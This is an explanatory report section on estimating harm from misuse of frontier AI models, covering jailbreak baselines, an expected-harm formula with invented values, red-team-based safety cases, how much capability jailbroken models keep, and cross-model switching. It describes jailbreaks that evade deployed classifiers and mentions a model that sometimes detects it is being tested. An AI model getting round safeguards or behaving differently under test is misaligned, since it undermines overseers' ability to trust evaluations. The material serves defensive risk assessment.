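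The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts static baselines, which stay fixed, with dynamic ones, which follow the tools available at the time. A static baseline is clear and consistent but can hold back a careful company while less careful ones proceed. A dynamic baseline adapts to new circumstances but may allow a gradual rise in risk, which the report calls "risk creep". The Forum did not choose between them.

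A static baseline also becomes misleading with age. If assessors still compared models with the tools of early December 2021, finding Log4Shell would count as a major capability gain, although scanners now detect it. A company using that baseline would spend effort blocking help that attackers no longer need.

The comparison can also become circular. If two companies' models both give dangerous help after a jailbreak, and each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can report a capability gain of zero. Anthropic avoided this in June by comparing Fable with what other models did without a bypass. But five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit were Anthropic's own earlier releases, so a company's past releases can make its next failure count as less severe.

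Assessors could avoid much of the problem by reporting each jailbreak against two baselines. Comparing it with the tools available today would show how urgently it needs fixing, and comparing it with a fixed set of tools from a stated date would show how much help attackers have gained since then. If the first score stayed near zero while the second kept rising, regulators would know that small increases were adding up, even though no single release had caused a large one.

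## Can both kinds of measure feed one estimate of risk?

A severity scale rates a single jailbreak, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate the harm from everyone who might misuse it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm with a standard formula, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from each success. Splitting the chance of success into parts lets the formula use both prevalence and attack success rates.

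### Five factors

Suppose a company wants to estimate how much harm its model will add in a year by helping people break into business networks:

**added harm = people who try × chance of breaking the safeguard × chance of avoiding detection × uplift × harm per success**

| Factor | Evidence | Middle value (invented) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | Confirmed misuse, corrected for recall | 1,000 | 250–4,000 |
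| Chance of breaking the safeguard | Attack success rate at a realistic budget | 10% | 4–25% |
| Chance of avoiding detection | Tests of monitoring and bans | 40% | 20–80% |
| Uplift | Trials with and without the model | 5 percentage points | 1.25–20 points |
| Harm per success | Past incidents | $2 million | $0.8–5 million |

Prevalence and enforcement metrics help estimate how many people attempt misuse. If reviewers confirm 200 misusers and monitoring has a recall of 20%, about 1,000 people tried. The estimate falls to 250 if recall is 80% and rises to 4,000 if it is 5%. Companies tend to overestimate recall, so the true number may be near the top of this range.

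An attack success rate is useful here only if the testers' budget is close to what these people would spend. Uplift here means the increase in each person's chance of a successful break-in.

With the middle values, 100 of the 1,000 people break the safeguard and 40 of those avoid detection. Their 5-point uplift leads to two extra break-ins, which cost $4 million.

Using every low value gives $20,000, and using every high value gives $800 million. That range is too wide, because five independent guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If each factor is uncertain by a multiple *mᵢ* either way, the multiple *m* for the product follows from:

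(ln *m*)² = Σ (ln *mᵢ*)²

The multiples in the table are 4, 2.5, 2, 4 and 2.5, so *m* is about 12. If the five ranges are 90% intervals, the 90% interval for added harm is about $350,000 to $46 million. The average is higher than the middle value because the high estimates are much further from the middle than the low ones. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, average harm is about $12 million, which is about three times what a company would get by multiplying its five best guesses.

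Better red-teaming would barely narrow this range. Knowing the exact chance of breaking the safeguard would reduce the company's uncertainty only from a factor of 12 to a factor of 10, while knowing the number of people and the uplift instead would reduce it to a factor of about four.

The calculation also treats the factors as unrelated. Suppose 100 skilled people always break the safeguard and the other 900 never do. The average success rate is still 10%, but if skilled people avoid detection 80% of the time, 80 get through instead of 40. A company should therefore calculate the harm separately for novices and experts and add the results.

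For common harms, much of this is unnecessary because the prevalence of harmful answers already reflects how many people try and how many succeed. The company can measure that prevalence directly and multiply it by the harm per answer.

### A safety case based on red-team effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could build one from red-teaming results:

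1. The developer sets a limit on expected harm and identifies how the model could help a novice cause it.
2. Experts write harmful requests that represent what such a person would ask.
3. Red-teamers try to get answers while the developer records their time. Each answer scores from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's).
4. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time whenever a red-teamer would have lost an account.
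5. The developer extrapolates from these results to estimate how long any number of answers would take.
6. An "uplift model" converts the extra time into risk.

In the uplift model, *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

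The developer calculates this once with the safeguarded model available and once without it. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

Safeguards reduce risk by making each answer take longer. A person who can use *Q* answers a day from an unprotected model needs *r*/*Q* days to use *r* answers. If getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, the person needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success.

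For example, suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day. That takes 20 days with an unprotected model, 50 days if safeguards add half a day per answer, and 200 days with no model at all. Suppose 40% of people would persist for 20 days, 10% for 50 and 1% for 200, and that a tenth of those who persist succeed. Out of 100 attempts a year, the unprotected model leads to 4 successes, the safeguarded model to 1, and no model to 0.1. The safeguards cut the number of successes the model adds from 3.9 to 0.9 a year.

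If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, *E*(*r*) falls to nearly zero for everyone and most of that protection disappears. The developer in the safety case therefore keeps red-teaming after release and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of forecasting that risk will exceed the limit. In one simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because each attempt was slow. Responding within a month would have been fast enough in that case, but the simulation used example values.

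#### Assumptions and weak links

The uplift model assumes that:

- novices need at least two weeks to succeed;
- a fixed number of people try each year, at a steady rate;
- their attempts are independent;
- the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes;
- safeguards don't change what people ask or in what order;
- people aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

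Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but say that developers can make all of them err on the side of caution. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts looks especially doubtful, because a capable model might lead people to try who otherwise never would. A cautious developer would have to guess how many more people would try.

The biggest weakness is that red-teaming supplies only *E*(*r*). The number of attempts, the damage and people's persistence come from expert judgement, and the chance of success comes from experts and capability tests. Clymer and colleagues call their example a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The method also works badly when a few answers are enough to cause great harm, because the developer would have no time to respond.

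Two other claims in the safety case look weaker in 2026. One is that safeguards will stay in place, but Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers never ran on its contractors' exchanges. The other is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Clymer and colleagues based this partly on 2025 models being unable to fake good behaviour reliably. GPT-6 Astra sometimes detects that it is in a test, so a developer would need fresh evidence.

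### How much ability does a jailbroken model keep?

A jailbreak might get an answer but make it worse, which would reduce uplift. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, 24 people with no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. The group with a jailbroken model did no better than the group with only internet search, despite having an extra day. The group with an unprotected model did significantly better than both. But each group had only eight people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would reduce uplift in the same way.

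Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this loss shrinks as models improve. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of harmless science questions, mostly about biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
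|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biology knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gene cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from gene cloning. On the other four sets, it lost an average of about 3.5%.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their average is weak evidence about an attack that would work. The strongest attack evaded a deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time on 25 harmful biology prompts, and it lowered Opus 4.6's score on the harmless questions by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for leading models shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the models much less capable. If the company in the earlier example had halved its uplift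 figure to allow for worse answers, it would have reported $2 million instead of $4 million without good evidence for the reduction.

The loss was larger when the model worked as an agent. On 30 longer biology tasks, nine jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without the refusals that safety training adds. Zhu and colleagues call this result preliminary. They tested only Claude models, with harmless substitutes for dangerous questions, and a determined attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better.

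A high score doesn't necessarily mean high uplift either. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall benefit in laboratory work. But so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

Anterola and colleagues explain how a knowledgeable model could still provide little uplift. Building a biological weapon takes several stages, and the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each stage. If a novice has a 50% chance of planning correctly and then a 2% chance of completing the physical work, perfect planning help raises the total only from 1% to 2%. But this calculation can understate risk if it overlooks alternative ways to complete a stage. Two independent methods that each have a 10% chance of working give a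 19% chance that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues also warn that AI design tools and laboratory automation are weakening the physical barriers.

### GovAI's proposed standard for biological misuse

Companies can compare estimates like these only if they report the same things. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The table lists the paper's seven recommendations and how each could improve a risk estimate.

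| Recommendation | Use in a risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Report results on shared benchmarks by type of biological risk, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts | Comparable figures for blocked harm and wrongful blocks |
| Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards | Chance of breaking the safeguard, and remaining uplift |
| Assess each major product or form of access separately | Different values where safeguards differ |
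| Specify how requirements rise with biological uplift within a capability tier | A stricter limit on breaks as uplift grows |
| Report how new findings change the assessment | Current values instead of those from launch |
| Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models improve | Fewer wrongful blocks |
| Add oversight wherever a company relaxes restrictions | Chance of detecting misuse by vetted users |

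The fourth recommendation addresses a gap in rules that require the same safeguards for every model in a capability tier, even though those models can provide very different amounts of uplift. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* similarly argues that policymakers need ways to distinguish marginal help from dangerous uplift.

The five-factor formula gives an estimate of how much stronger the safeguards would need to be. In the earlier example, 4% of people broke the safeguard and avoided detection. If uplift doubled from 5 to 10 points, that share would have to fall to 2% to keep expected harm the same. If the more capable model also attracted twice as many misusers, the share would have to fall to 1%.

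GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several results to judge whether a product can withstand a particular kind of attacker. It notes that current evaluations mostly test the model's own safeguards and neglect others, such as access controls and monitoring. A combined level would need evidence on those too, because otherwise a product with a strong classifier could be rated highly despite weak account checks.

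Evaluators also need to agree on what each kind of test can show. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is developing methods for comparing biological evaluations across organisations. It distinguishes between tests of a model's abilities, tests of its safeguards, and tests of how much it helps people, because each supports different conclusions.

### What if attackers use another model?

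An accurate risk estimate for one company's model can still be a poor guide to total harm, because people can use other models. To measure how easily they could do so with plainly worded requests, Marshall and colleagues gave 52 models 398 biology prompts that models should refuse to answer for general users. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Trying several models added little for an attacker. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and using six models raised the total only to 388. The study didn't check whether the answers were accurate or useful, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is less capable than the leading models, so these figures measure access to answers rather than uplift.

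To include switching in the earlier example, suppose all 1,000 people can also use a permissive model that gives 4 points of uplift. That model adds 40 break-ins a year, or $80 million. The safeguarded model now adds only 1 further point for the 40 people who get through, or $0.8 million. Its measured contribution has fallen by 80%, although its safeguards haven't changed and the public is much worse off. Making its safeguards perfect would prevent only about 1% of the $80.8 million total.

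The company's safeguards matter much more if its model is far ahead of the permissive ones, but that lead may not last. Marshall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that models with publicly available weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company should therefore report both total harm and its own contribution, and recalculate both when a rival releases a new model.

Safeguards also change quickly. When Marshall and colleagues re-tested four models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. An estimate based on the earlier tests would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

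### Is such an uncertain estimate worth making?

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report gives no number for the risk from biological and similar weapons, because no solid real-world statistics could support one. Anthropic instead aimed to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Anterola and colleagues likewise give no total for biological risk. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of how many people will attempt one, how often they will succeed or how many people they will harm.

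There is more data on cybercrime, but the estimates are still rough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the number of attackers, their chance of success at each stage and the damage per attack. Its estimates assume unrestricted access to AI, so calculating how much harm safeguards prevent would also require red-team results.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that the most advanced models would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime losses if anyone could use them through a public interface. The estimate scales with total cybercrime losses, which they put at $500 billion (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). That uncertainty alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion, and many other inputs are illustrative guesses. The estimate is more useful for showing which crimes contribute most to the added losses. About 73% comes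 from common crimes such as phishing, where AI may also help defenders. Even if defensive AI offset all of those losses, about $18 billion would remain, far above the $1 billion benchmark they use.

Red-team results are also uncertain, because paid testers differ from real attackers. The testers may be more skilled, but they can't legally steal accounts and may stop once they have earned a reward. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying testers for success, excluding anyone with shares in the developer, and giving testers the same resources as a real attacker. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or about $520 an hour if finding one took 50 hours. Someone who could earn more by using or selling the jailbreak would have little reason to report it.

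A pass or fail verdict depends on the same unknowns, but readers can't see what was assumed about them. Suppose a regulator tolerates $10 million of added harm a year and passes any safeguard that at most 10% of attackers can break. With the other middle values from the earlier example, this rule keeps harm within the limit only if no more than 2,500 people try to break the safeguard. An explicit estimate lets critics challenge that number, but only if they can see it, so the company should publish every factor with its range and source, not just the final figure.

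Comparing two safeguards on the same model requires much less information. If a new classifier halves the chance of a break and nothing else changes, it halves the added harm whether 250 people try or 4,000. The company can make that comparison from red-teaming alone, but it needs the other factors to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable.
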